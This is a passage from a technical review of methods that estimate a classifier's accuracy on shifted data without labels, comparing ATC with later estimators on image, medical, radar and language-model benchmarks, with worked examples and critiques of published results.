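COTT roughly halves ATC-NE's error on the CIFAR-10 corruptions and cuts it by about two thirds on familiar subpopulations of Nonliving-26. On unseen subpopulations it lowers the error by six points to 10.46, which is still large.

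The first five rows suit COTT because their source and target have the same class proportions. The other four come from WILDS, where the proportions change. COTT beat ATC-NE on two of these and lost on the other two. Its worst result was on CivilComments, where Lu and colleagues say the change in proportions made it overestimate the error.

AC also had lower error than ATC-NE on RxRx1 and CivilComments. In the 2022 experiments, ATC had the lower error on CivilComments, so the ranking on that dataset seems to depend on details of the setup. COT also beat COTT on both datasets. Averaging therefore worked better than thresholding on these datasets whether or not the estimator fixed the class proportions, so pseudo-label shift alone can't explain why ATC-NE did worse than AC.

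Lu and colleagues also tested the assumption directly, by resampling the balanced test sets with mildly different class proportions. On unseen subpopulations of Nonliving-26, COTT kept its lead, with an error of 8.71 against 16.08 for ATC-NE. On the CIFAR-10 corruptions, where COTT had clearly beaten ATC before the resampling, its error rose from 1.70 to 4.00, above ATC-NE's 3.13. They conclude that their methods remain the best under mild label shift, which is true of most of their datasets.

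### Radar at sea

The most lopsided result against ATC comes from a radar study. Zang and colleagues trained networks to tell ships and buoys from clutter, the unwanted echoes from waves. Clutter changes with the weather, and nobody can label the echoes quickly enough to check a detector in use. They used 71 recordings from a coastal radar in Yantai, China, made over three days in seas from calm to rough. They trained each of eight detectors on one recording and tested it on the other 70.

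They tested ATC with both scores, along with COT and COTT under new names. Their main measure is a balanced MAE. To compute it, they group the recordings into ranges of true error, take the MAE within each range, and average the results with equal weight. With two classes, target or clutter, the balanced MAE was 32.17 points for AC, 27.09 for both versions of ATC, 3.76 for COT and 2.17 for COTT. With five classes, it was 31.41 points for ATC-NE and 6.20 for COTT.

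The balanced measure makes ATC look worse than a plain average would, because it gives a few recordings with very high error the same weight as many recordings with low error. But ATC substantially underestimated the error on the high-error recordings, which are the ones a user most needs to know about. Zang and colleagues also compared the estimates with the pseudo-label shift, a lower bound on the true error. As the number of classes grew, many of ATC's estimates fell below half of that bound.

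COTT's success here depends on targets making up about the same share of the echoes in every recording. Zang and colleagues assume this because they attribute most of the loss in performance to changing clutter. The assumption is plausible for one stretch of coast over three days with the same two buoys in view. A radar moved to a busier shipping lane would pick up more ships, and COTT would count some of the correctly detected ones as errors.

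### Common and rare classes

A single threshold can fail even when predictions don't pile up in the wrong classes, because it treats all predicted classes alike. A network trained on many healthy patients and few sick ones tends to label sick patients as healthy, but rarely the reverse. According to *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2022), such a network is overconfident when it predicts a common class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one.

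ATC's threshold then balances missed errors in one class against false alarms in another. Suppose the classifier labels 800 of 1,000 validation X-rays healthy and 200 pneumonia:

| Predicted class | Predictions | Wrong | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 800 | 48 (6%) | 24 (3%) |
| Pneumonia | 200 | 20 (10%) | 44 (22%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 68 | 68 |

The totals match, as ATC requires. If half of the target predictions are pneumonia and the percentages within each row stay the same, the true error is 8%, but ATC estimates 12.5%. If the classifier never predicts pneumonia, the true error is 6% and ATC estimates 3%.

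Li and colleagues give each predicted class j its own threshold t_j, which satisfies

share of class-j validation predictions scoring above t_j = accuracy of those predictions

The estimated accuracy is the share of target predictions that score above the threshold for their own predicted class. In the example, this estimate is correct for any mix of healthy and pneumonia predictions. It relies on false alarms and missed errors staying balanced within each predicted class.

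To test this, Li and colleagues trained a network on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. Across 95 corruptions, separate thresholds cut ATC's MAE from 4.6 to 2.8 points. They also trained a network on skin lesions and tested it on six collections from other institutions. Class proportions varied among these collections, with ordinary moles making up 34% of one and 99% of another. Separate thresholds cut the error on them from 7.1 to 5.8 points. This is the 18% improvement reported in the paper's abstract, but it wasn't statistically significant, and the spread of the errors was larger than their mean.

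The gains were much larger for segmentation, where a network classifies every point in a scan. The usual measure is the Dice score, which compares the overlap between the predicted and the true region with their sizes. For brain lesions, ATC's error in estimating the Dice score was 30.4 points, and separate thresholds cut it to 1.6. Almost every point in a brain scan is background, so a single threshold reflects how well the network recognizes background. But the new version also fits its lesion threshold to the Dice score instead of accuracy. Some of the improvement may come from that change, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

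In a larger 2026 study, Li and colleagues added an imbalanced CIFAR-100 and more skin data, for 197 shifts in all. Using a separate threshold for each class reduced ATC's error from 4.38 to 3.50 points, or from 4.45 to 2.93 with temperature scaling. Li and colleagues also tested target data containing only the two rarest classes of the imbalanced CIFAR-10. Class-specific versions of the estimators cut the error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still far too high for the estimates to be useful. In that target, every prediction of a common class is wrong, but the thresholds for those classes come from source data in which most such predictions were right.

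Separate thresholds for each class can also increase ATC's error when there are many classes. In *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) tested them, together with a separate temperature for each class, on fifteen varied image datasets. The combination lowered ATC's error on ten of them, and halved it on the FMoW satellite images, from 2.72 to 1.36 points. But the error rose from 1.90 to 5.39 points on a re-collected ImageNet test set, and from 6.02 to 8.87 on RxRx1. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and RxRx1 has 1,139, so the most likely reason is that there were too few validation images per class to fit the thresholds and temperatures reliably.

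### When a disease becomes more or less common

Separate thresholds don't in general handle a change in prevalence, the share of patients who have a disease, because it also changes how often a given prediction is right. For example, if a classifier detects 80% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, only 46% of its pneumonia predictions are correct at a prevalence of 5%, compared with 87% at a prevalence of 30%.

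The pneumonia threshold picks up only part of this improvement. If it flags 70% of the wrong pneumonia predictions, it must also flag 36% of the correct ones for the number flagged to equal the number wrong on the source data. The score distributions of correct and wrong pneumonia predictions are the same at the new hospital, so the estimated change in error is about a third (0.70 − 0.36 = 0.34) of the true change. ATC with a separate threshold estimates that 60% of the pneumonia predictions at the new hospital are correct, but 87% are.

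In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (2025), Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues found this kind of failure in real chest X-rays. They tested ATC and CM-ATC, a version with separate thresholds for positive and negative predictions. CM-ATC is named after the confusion matrix, the table of right and wrong predictions for each class. It can also estimate recall, the share of sick patients that the classifier finds, which doctors often care about more than accuracy.

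Suppose a classifier makes 200 positive predictions, 70% of which score above their threshold, and 800 negative predictions, 95% of which score above theirs. CM-ATC estimates 140 true positives, 60 false positives, 760 true negatives and 40 false negatives. The estimated accuracy is 90%, but the estimated recall is only 140 out of 180, or 78%.

Flühmann and colleagues used three public collections of X-rays and three conditions, such as fluid around the lungs. They trained a classifier for each condition on each collection and tested it on all three. On held-out images from the training collection, the methods estimated accuracy to within 0.7 points on average. On the other two collections, the average error was about 5 points. They didn't measure how far the collections differ, so the cause of the larger errors is unclear. CM-ATC did best overall across the measures.

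Their simulated shifts are more informative. In the first, they drew two white bars on some of the X-rays so that the bars matched the diagnosis in 80% of the training and validation images. The bars act much like the background in the toy problem with cows and camels. They then varied this share from 0% to 100% in the target images.

In the toy problem, ATC follows this kind of shift exactly, but with a real network its estimate captured only part of the decline in accuracy. ATC and CM-ATC overestimated accuracy when misleading bars became more common and underestimated it when those bars became rarer, though both still did better than the other estimators in the test. The results suggest that ATC responds in the right direction when familiar groups change size, but they don't support the exact balance that the theorem relies on.

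In the second simulation, Flühmann and colleagues varied the prevalence of fluid around the lungs, originally 38%, between 5% and 95% without altering the images. All the estimators were accurate near 38%, but their errors grew as the prevalence moved away from it. CM-ATC was better than plain ATC at estimating measures that depend on prevalence, such as the share of positive predictions that are correct, but its errors were still high.

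COT wouldn't help here, because it assumes the old prevalence still holds. Flühmann and colleagues recommend that hospitals run a separate check for distribution shift alongside any such estimator. Li and colleagues (2026) say their method works best when the class proportions, the kinds of patients and the meaning of the labels all stay the same. They advise labeling a small sample of the target data when the relation between confidence and correctness may have changed.

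### Inputs far from the source data

The method can also miss errors on data unlike anything in training. A network's confidence reflects how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes, so an unfamiliar input that lies far from every boundary can get high confidence, even though the network never learned what such inputs are.

Roschewitz and Glocker deal with this by measuring distance in the network's feature space, the list of numbers that its second-to-last layer computes for each image. The check has four steps:

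1. Compute the features of the training images, or of a random 50,000 if there are more.
2. For each validation image, find the 25 nearest training images and average the distances to them.
3. Set a cut-off at the 99th percentile of these averages, so that 1% of the validation images lie beyond it.
4. Count a target prediction as correct only if its confidence is above ATC's threshold and its average distance is below the cut-off.

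The preferred version has a separate distance cut-off for each class. The assumption is that the classifier gets distant inputs wrong.

The check can only lower ATC's estimate of accuracy. It rejects some wrong predictions that ATC accepted, but also some correct ones. It therefore helps when ATC's estimate is too high, as it tends to be under large natural shifts, and hurts when the estimate is too low. On fresh source data, about 1% of the images fall beyond the cut-off, and the classifier probably labeled most of them correctly, so the check makes the estimate up to about one percentage point too low.

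Roschewitz and Glocker tested it with 18 to 259 networks per task. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) in percentage points when all classes share one confidence threshold and each class has its own distance cut-off.

| Target data | ATC | ATC with distance check | COT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, re-collected | 1.90 | 0.64 | 5.70 |
| ImageNet, sketches | 6.05 | 3.28 | 4.62 |
| ImageNet-A | 26.81 | 17.95 | 31.73 |
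| Nonliving-26, unseen subpopulations | 16.71 | 14.53 | 21.38 |
| Camelyon17 tissue images | 6.86 | 4.71 | 3.07 |
| RxRx1 cell images | 6.02 | 3.86 | 2.36 |
| House numbers, after training on handwritten digits | 49.52 | 15.96 | 15.17 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sketches, after training on photographs (PACS) | 45.98 | 26.21 | 12.61 |
| iWildCam animal photographs | 7.15 | 9.13 | 7.72 |

The median reduction in ATC's error over all the tasks was 30%. The largest gain by far was on house numbers, which look very different from handwritten digits on a plain background. The check reduced the error much less for unseen subpopulations, plausibly because a network can place a new kind of object in the middle of a familiar class's features, where its distance looks normal. For example, a Dalmatian that the network represents as a typical cow would pass both tests.

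On iWildCam, which has 182 kinds of animals, the check made the estimate worse. Roschewitz and Glocker explain that the validation set didn't include all the animals, so the cut-off didn't reliably identify unfamiliar images. On PACS, the check can reject many images that the network classifies correctly, because paintings and cartoons are so far from photographs. Roschewitz and Glocker argue that a false alert is safer than false confidence. That is reasonable for a hospital, but a very low estimate may then mean only that the images are unfamiliar. The Caltech photographs in Deng and Zheng's experiments were far from the training data but easier to classify, and a distance check could give a very inaccurate estimate on images like those.

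The check is also harder to share with a new hospital than ATC, because it needs the features of thousands of training images as well as ATC's single number. Sharing those features may be a problem if the hospital that owns the images has to protect patient privacy. The check is still quicker than COT, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of target images unless the user splits them into batches. In Roschewitz and Glocker's tests on one large ImageNet network, the distance version took about 300 seconds and COT took more than 3,500.

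### Inputs designed to fool the classifier

The hardest case for ATC is probably an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. An attack that raises the probability of a wrong class can also make the classifier highly confident in that class. If the attack succeeds on every input and pushes every confidence above the threshold, ATC estimates 100% accuracy when the true accuracy is zero.

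No method that uses only the output probabilities can rule out this kind of attack, because the attacker can influence those probabilities directly. COT's assumption of fixed class proportions would help if the attack sent every image to the same class, but COT would also fail if the attacker spread the wrong predictions over the classes in the usual proportions.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, use the network's parameters instead. Their method takes a classifier that began as a pre-trained network, and works as follows:

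1. The classifier labels the target data with its own predictions.
2. A fresh copy of the pre-trained network trains on the target data with these labels.
3. Another fresh copy trains on the same number of source examples, as a reference.
4. The projection norm is the distance between the parameters of the two copies. A larger distance suggests a higher error.

The idea is that a copy trained on the classifier's predictions for the target images picks up only part of what the classifier learned. The less those images have in common with the training images, the more the copy misses and the further it ends up from the reference. Yu and colleagues work this out for linear models, where a shift can change the inputs in directions that never varied in training. The projection norm contains information about those directions that the classifier's outputs lack.

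Yu and colleagues compared ATC with other methods and report that only the projection norm had non-trivial performance on adversarial examples. The difference was much smaller on ordinary corruptions, for which they give detailed ATC results. They measured R², the share of the variation in true error that a straight-line fit to the estimates explains. On CIFAR-100, R² averaged 0.972 for the projection norm and 0.939 for ATC. Most of the projection norm's advantage came from the hardest datasets. All the methods did well when the true error was under 40%, but ATC often underestimated larger errors.

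Lu and colleagues repeated this comparison and got a result less favorable to the projection norm. On CIFAR-100, its average R² was 0.868, compared with 0.873 for ATC and 0.994 for COT. On CIFAR-10, it still beat ATC. Class proportions stay the same in both datasets, which suits COT. Lu and colleagues note that the projection norm also tends to overestimate the error when the proportions change.

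For someone who already uses ATC, Yu and colleagues' most useful finding may be that ATC's errors closely track those of AC but not those of the projection norm. For one network on CIFAR-100, they fitted a line from each method's output to the true error and compared the residuals. The residuals of ATC and AC had a correlation of 0.98, so agreement between the two is hardly any evidence that either is right. The correlation between ATC and the projection norm was −0.19. Averaging ATC and the projection norm raised R² only slightly, from 0.978 to 0.982, but there was little room for improvement.

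The projection norm takes much more work than ATC because it requires new training for every target dataset. It also needs a lot of target data. On CIFAR-100, R² fell from 0.942 with 1,000 target images to 0.466 with 100. The projection norm measures a distance between parameters, so a user who wants an accuracy percentage has to fit a regression on labeled examples of shifted data. A regression fitted on blurred or noisy pictures may not hold for pictures that an attacker has altered.

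## How later estimators compare with the method, 2022 to 2026

ATC reduces each prediction to one score from one classifier. But a classifier's outputs also show which classes it favors, and a developer who has trained several classifiers can compare their predictions. Estimators that use this extra information often beat ATC in published tests, though most need more computation and some don't produce an accuracy estimate.

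### Several networks on one line

Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that when many networks face the same shift, plotting their target accuracy against their source accuracy often gives a straight line. This line can be used to predict a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but finding it takes target labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the line without target labels by measuring agreement, which is how often two networks predict the same class. Where the accuracies fall on a line, plotting target agreement against source agreement for many pairs of networks also gives a line, with almost the same slope and intercept. On the FMoW satellite images, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement.

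The fit is better after a probit transform, which replaces a share with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the curve below it. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The simpler of their two algorithms, ALine-S, fits a line with slope a and intercept b to the transformed agreements, and then uses it for accuracy:

probit(target accuracy) = a × probit(source accuracy) + b

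If the slope is 0.8 and the intercept is −0.3, a network with 90% source accuracy gets 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.3, or 0.73, which corresponds to a target accuracy of 77%.

The other algorithm, ALine-D, also takes account of how much each network agrees with the others on the target. For every pair of networks it sets up the equation

average probit target accuracy = probit(target agreement) + a × (average probit source accuracy − probit(source agreement))

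Every term on the right-hand side is known. Three networks make three pairs, and each pair gives one equation, which is just enough to solve for the three unknown accuracies. With more networks, ALine-D finds the best fit.

The earlier two-network method uses the networks' agreement rate as its accuracy estimate, so it fails when they share mistakes. The line depends only on how agreement changes from source to target, so it is less affected when networks agree too often on both. It also doesn't require a calibrated ensemble. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of performance predictors, plain agreement ranked classifiers better on the RxRx1 cell images than on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes (rank correlations of 0.979 and 0.926), although calibration was much worse on RxRx1.

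Baek and colleagues compared their algorithms with ATC-NE on ten shifts, using at least 150 networks for most shifts. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) in percentage points for seven of the shifts. For the last two shifts in the table, the networks' agreement does not fall on a line.

| Target data | ATC-NE | ALine-S | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, re-collected | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
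| CIFAR-10, fog | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.45 |
| ImageNet, re-collected | 1.14 | 2.08 | 2.06 |
| FMoW satellite images | 1.53 | 1.44 | 1.30 |
| RxRx1 cell images | 2.97 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Camelyon17 tissue images | 11.93 | 8.31 | 5.47 |
| iWildCam animal photographs | 12.12 | 6.01 | 4.95 |

ALine-D had a lower error than ATC on eight of the ten shifts, but the gain was less than half a point on most of those where agreement is on a line. Baek and colleagues helped ATC by using the better of its results with and without temperature scaling, a choice that a user without labels couldn't make. Their averages include weak networks because they cover many networks on one target, whereas the 2022 averages covered a few networks on many targets. Their plots show that ATC does worst on networks with low target accuracy.

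ALine's more useful advantage may be that a user can check without labels whether agreement falls on a line, and distrust the estimate if it doesn't. ATC has no such check. However, the link between the two lines has been observed but not proved, and it holds only for neural networks. For random forests and other older classifiers, the slopes don't match.

Baek and colleagues also state that ALine-D beats earlier methods even where accuracy does not fall on a line. ALine-D did beat ATC in those cases, but on iWildCam average confidence (AC) had a lower error (4.46 points) than ALine-D (4.95). In October 2026, Li and colleagues still described ATC as consistently among the best methods, but their evidence was the original experiments and the study by Baek and colleagues, in which ATC mostly came second.

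This estimator requires at least two networks besides the classifier. Someone who has trained only one network can use copies saved during its training, which gave average errors of 2.19 points on re-collected CIFAR-10 and 3.61 on re-collected ImageNet. This takes little extra work for a developer who kept the copies, but a hospital that received only the finished classifier would not have them.

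### Fine-tuned foundation models

A foundation model is a large network, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Adaptation often changes little of the network. Linear probing, for example, trains only a new final layer. Classifiers that share a foundation model may therefore make the same mistakes on shifted data, in which case their agreement falls much less than their accuracy.

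*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways of making such classifiers differ: randomly initializing the final layer, changing the order of the training examples, and training on different subsets of the examples. Only random initialization reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. For linear probes on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, ALine-D's error on CIFAR-10 corruptions was 14.6% with random initialization and 37.0% with reordered data. These errors are percentages of the true accuracy, so an estimate of 45% when the true accuracy is 50% is a 10% error.

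The comparison with ATC covers CLIP and a mix of GPT, OPT and Llama language models that the researchers fine-tuned on two kinds of task: judging how two sentences relate, and answering a question by picking out words from a passage. For the question-answering task, the ATC score was the probability of the chosen first word times the probability of the chosen last word.

| Model and target data | Agreement on a line? | ATC | ALine-S |
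|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, re-collected ImageNet | Yes | 3.02 | 8.43 |
| CLIP, FMoW satellite images | Yes | 12.17 | 7.29 |
| Language models, questions about Reddit posts | Yes | 19.06 | 3.48 |
| Language models, sentence pairs from another dataset (SNLI) | Yes | 6.30 | 2.10 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | No | 42.77 | 56.67 |
| CLIP, ImageNet with Gaussian noise | No | 13.21 | 47.26 |
| CLIP, iWildCam animal photographs | No | 37.25 | 25.29 |

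ALine-S beat ATC on 14 of the 16 targets in the main comparison. ATC did especially badly on OfficeHome, which has pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. Its errors there ranged from 28% to 84%, while ALine-S's ranged from 10% to 14%. But the main comparison leaves out shifts where agreement is not on a line. The appendix has twelve such shifts, and ATC beat both versions of ALine on ten of them. A developer with several networks could therefore use ALine where the agreements form a line and ATC where they don't, since checking this needs no labels. ATC's 43% error on noisy CIFAR-10 images would still be too large to act on.

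One of the language results makes me doubt that the study applied ATC correctly. On a second set of sentence pairs that barely differs from the source data, ATC's error was 12%, while every other method's was below 1%. ATC reproduces the source accuracy by construction when the data doesn't change, so a coding error or a large number of tied scores seems more likely than a real failure of the method.

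The CLIP test also used only linear probes with a fixed list of classes, so it covers CLIP's image features but not its ability to classify pictures from a written description. The agreement line did not hold for language models that answer without any fine-tuning. Saved copies of one such model, OLMo 7B, showed only a weak linear relation between source and target.

### An upper limit on the error

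For a hospital deciding whether to trust a classifier, a limit on how bad it could be may be more useful than a best guess. Rosenfeld and Garg get such a limit from their second classifier, the critic, which agrees with the first on the source and disagrees with it as much as possible on the target. If the true labels raise the error by no more than the critic's labels would:

target error ≤ source error + (critic's disagreement on the target − critic's disagreement on the source) + sampling allowance

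Suppose the X-ray classifier has a source error of 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the source images and 30% of the target images. The first three terms give 38%. With 10,000 images from each hospital, the allowance for a bound that holds with 99% probability is 3.4 points, so the target error is at most about 41%. The allowance is much larger for small targets, exceeding 18 points for some BREEDS targets in the experiments, which had only 68 images.

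The critic is a linear classifier that takes the first network's features or logits as input. It takes less compute to train than another network would, but the user needs both source and target data and has to train it several times, keeping the version that disagrees most. Using only the logits as input limits how much the critic can disagree, which tightens the bound.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on eleven image benchmarks, with networks from several training methods and temperature scaling for the older estimators:

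| Method | MAE (points) | Accuracy overestimated | Average overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 88% of cases | 11.8 |
| ATC-NE | 6.7 | 70% | 8.4 |
| COT | 6.9 | 74% | 8.5 |
| Bound from features | 28.1 | 0% | None |
| Bound from logits | 15.0 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Bound from logits, no sampling allowance | 8.3 | 24% | 7.2 |

ATC overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases, by an average of 8.4 points. Its mean absolute error was 6.7 points, which implies that its underestimates were off by about 2.7 points on average.

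Rosenfeld and Garg subtracted a safety margin from the estimates of ATC and all the other older estimators. They chose the margin using all but one of the datasets, then applied it to the one left out. The corrected estimates came close to the intended level of safety but didn't reach it, and their average error rose above that of the bound.

The bound is known to be less reliable for networks trained to make source and target features hard to tell apart, because this training also makes it hard for the critic to disagree on one and not the other. For such networks, the bound from logits failed in 25% of cases, while ATC overestimated accuracy in 82%.

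A bound that is 15 points off on average may be too pessimistic to be useful, even where it holds. *ODD* (2025) tightens the bound by accounting for overlap between the two datasets. Where target inputs resemble source inputs, there is less reason for the critic to disagree, so the method uses a more optimistic critic there and keeps the pessimistic one for unfamiliar inputs.

### The whole table of outputs

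A user with only one network can still get more information from its outputs than ATC uses. The output probabilities for the target data form a table with a row for each input and a column for each class. ATC scores each row separately, so it can't detect that a network has put nearly every input in one class, which the columns would show.

*Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) measures both with the nuclear norm. This is the sum of the table's singular values, which describe how strongly it extends in each of its independent directions. Confident rows make the norm larger, and so does an even spread of predictions over the classes, which the paper calls dispersity. Dividing by the largest possible value, √(min(n, K) × n) for n inputs and K classes, gives a number of at most 1. For ten X-rays and two classes:

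| Outputs | ATC's estimate | Normalized nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| All certain, five in each class | 100% | 1.00 |
| All certain, eight in one class and two in the other | 100% | 0.95 |
| All certain, ten in one class | 100% | 0.71 |
| Both classes at 50% for every image | 0% | 0.50 |

ATC's estimates here hold for any threshold above 0.5. The norm falls as the predictions concentrate in one class, while ATC's estimate stays at 100%. This drop is useful if the classes are balanced. But if eight of the ten patients are healthy, the classifier in the second row may be perfect, and its norm is still lower. COT has the same weakness when class proportions change.

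The norm can't be read as an accuracy. In the third row, the norm is 0.71, but the classifier would be right only half the time on a balanced target. To convert the norm into an accuracy estimate, a user has to fit a regression on labeled datasets with shifts and assume that the new shift follows the same curve. The projection norm has the same problem, while ATC, COT and ALine estimate accuracy directly.

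*MANO* (2024) also produces a score that needs converting. It first rescales the logits in a way that depends on the data, to limit the harm from overconfident outputs, and then takes a norm of the whole table that gives the largest entries the most weight. Like the nuclear norm, it requires no further training and only one network. Its comparison on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over three networks, measures how closely each score follows the true accuracy:

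| Score | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.916 | 0.991 |
| ATC | 0.926 | 0.991 |
| Projection norm | 0.947 | 0.987 |
| COT | 0.987 | 0.995 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| MaNo | 0.996 | 0.995 |

Both matrix norms have a clearly higher R² than ATC, but all three have almost the same rank correlation. ATC therefore puts the corruptions in nearly the right order, and most of its disadvantage comes from its nonlinear relation to accuracy. Neither R² nor rank correlation measures the error of an estimate. For example, a score that is always 20 points too high has an R² of 1. The two norms would need a fitted regression before their MAE could be compared with ATC's. The test images also have balanced classes, which suits the nuclear norm.

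ATC remains a standard point of comparison. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) groups it with the measures that use confidence alone, and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) includes both versions of it, along with COTT and the projection norm, in a comparison by MAE. (The second paper prints the formula for negative entropy with a minus sign in front, which makes it ordinary entropy. Anyone who used that formula as printed would count the least certain predictions as correct.)

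### Answers from language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a probability distribution for each token but no single confidence for the whole answer. To use ATC, a researcher has to choose a score for the whole answer and decide what counts as the source. In practice, the source is one or more tasks with known answers, and the target is a new task. *Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data* (2024), for instance, sets a threshold on each known task, applies every threshold to the new task and averages the estimates. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) used ATC as a baseline for LLaMA and OPT models with about 7 and 13 billion parameters.

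Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) report the most detailed test in *Entropy Sentinel*. They gave nine models ten sets of mathematics and science questions, from school arithmetic to olympiad problems. For each token, they calculated the entropy of the 20 most likely options, which is high when the probability is spread evenly among them. They then reduced each answer's entropies to one number, such as the highest. If a model gets 60% of the source questions right, the threshold is set so that 60% of its source answers fall below it. If 35% of its answers on a new set fall below that threshold, its estimated accuracy on that set is 35%.

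They tried 17 such scores, using every combination of one to four question sets as the source and the remaining sets as targets. They also trained a more flexible alternative, a random forest that uses ten entropy statistics to predict whether each answer is correct and then averages its predictions.

| Method | Median MAE (points) |
|---|---|
| ATC, highest entropy of any token | 8 |
| ATC, sum of the entropies | 9 |
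| ATC, mean entropy | 15 |
| ATC, average negative log-probability | 17 |
| Random forest on ten statistics | 13 |

ATC with the best score beat the random forest overall. When the source combined an easy set with a very hard one, both had an error of 9 points. With that same source, the forest's error for one model, Phi-3.5-mini, was 3 points and ATC's was 6.

The choice of score matters far more here than it did for image classifiers. The worst of the 17 scores had a median error of 20 points, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro picked the best one by looking at the target results, which a user can't do. The best three scores all tend to grow with answer length, and the scores that average over tokens did much worse. This may be because models write longer answers to harder questions, so length helps predict accuracy. If so, a threshold could fail on a task where long answers are normal.

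The published figures also contain an inconsistency. Perplexity, average negative log-probability and length-normalized probability are transformations of one another, and all three separate right answers from wrong ones equally well in the study. ATC depends only on how a score ranks the answers, so it should give the same estimate with each. But the median error is 17 points for the first two and 20 for the third. This suggests a coding error affecting at least one of the three, though not the scores that did best.

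Memoli Buffa and Del Corro warn that entropies change with the sampling settings, the prompt and the answer format even if the model's ability stays the same. An operator who changes any of these should reset the threshold. ATC also requires answers that are either right or wrong, so Memoli Buffa and Del Corro couldn't use it in their second experiment, where another language model graded open-ended conversations on a scale. A random forest trained on those grades followed the grades closely for only four of the nine models.

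All nine models were small, with 3 to 20 billion parameters, and in the question-answering test they generated at most 2,048 tokens per answer. There appears to be no published test of ATC on the strongest language models of 2026, or on vision-language models that generate written answers to questions about images.

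## Averaging calibrated confidence against thresholding it, 2024 to 2026

Average confidence (AC) is the simplest estimator in most of these comparisons and often one of the least accurate. Kivimäki and colleagues argued in 2024 that the comparisons were hard to interpret because earlier studies hadn't reported how well calibrated their classifiers were on the target data, and AC depends on that calibration. They proved that if confidence is calibrated on the target data, AC is right on average, becomes more precise with more data, and has a computable confidence interval. ATC has no comparable guarantee, even when confidence is calibrated.

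Two of the four authors work at NannyML, whose monitoring software estimates accuracy by averaging calibrated confidence. They have an interest in AC looking good, but the proof is short enough to check, and their experiments show that the company's confidence intervals were much too wide.

### The proof and the interval

If confidence is calibrated on the target, P(correct | confidence = s) is s. Averaging over all target predictions gives

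target accuracy = average of P(correct | confidence = s) = average of s

The mean confidence of a random sample equals the population's in expectation, so AC is unbiased. Since confidence lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, and the mean of n independent confidences has a variance of at most 1/(4n). This bound shrinks to zero as n grows, so AC is also consistent. The standard deviation is at most 5 percentage points for 100 predictions and 2.2 for 500.

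The proof holds for any kind of shift, provided the classifier is calibrated on the target.

For the interval, Kivimäki and colleagues also assume that whether one prediction is correct doesn't affect whether the others are. The number of correct predictions then follows a Poisson binomial distribution, like the number of heads from tossing coins that each have their own known bias. For three X-rays with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the chance that all three predictions are correct is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432. The chances of two, one and no correct predictions are 0.444, 0.116 and 0.008. Adding up every combination would take too long for a large batch, but an algorithm based on the fast Fourier transform finds the exact distribution almost instantly. The 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end.

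Suppose a batch has 400 predictions with confidence 0.95 and 100 with confidence 0.6. AC estimates an accuracy of 88%, and the interval runs from about 85.4% to 90.6%. This is the likely range for the accuracy on those 500 images, which can differ from the hospital's long-run accuracy. The interval also treats each confidence as exact. If the classifier is overconfident by 10 points on every image, the interval will be 10 points too high, and it won't be any wider to reflect that error.

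Kivimäki and colleagues checked the intervals on simulated predictions that were calibrated by construction, with 10,000 batches at each size from 100 to 500. The 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, with or without a shift. NannyML's formula produced intervals that were far too wide and had the same width for every batch of a given size.

### How ATC fails on calibrated predictions

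A small example shows why calibration doesn't rescue ATC. Let the source confidences be calibrated and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The source accuracy is then 75%, and the threshold t has to put 25% of the predictions below it, so t = 0.625. The target confidences are also calibrated, but cover a different range:

| Range of target confidence | True accuracy | AC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 1.00 (as in the source) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
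| 0.50 to 0.75 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | 70% | 70% | 100% |

On the source, false alarms and missed errors each make up 14.1% of the predictions. In the second row, false alarms rise to 28.1% and missed errors only to 15.6%, so ATC overestimates the error by 12.5 points. In the third row, no false alarms remain to offset the missed errors. The last row is the most worrying because accuracy falls by 5 points while ATC's estimate of it rises by 25. Unlimited target data wouldn't help in any of these cases.

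All of these can be pure covariate shifts in which every target input also occurs in the source and keeps the same correct label.

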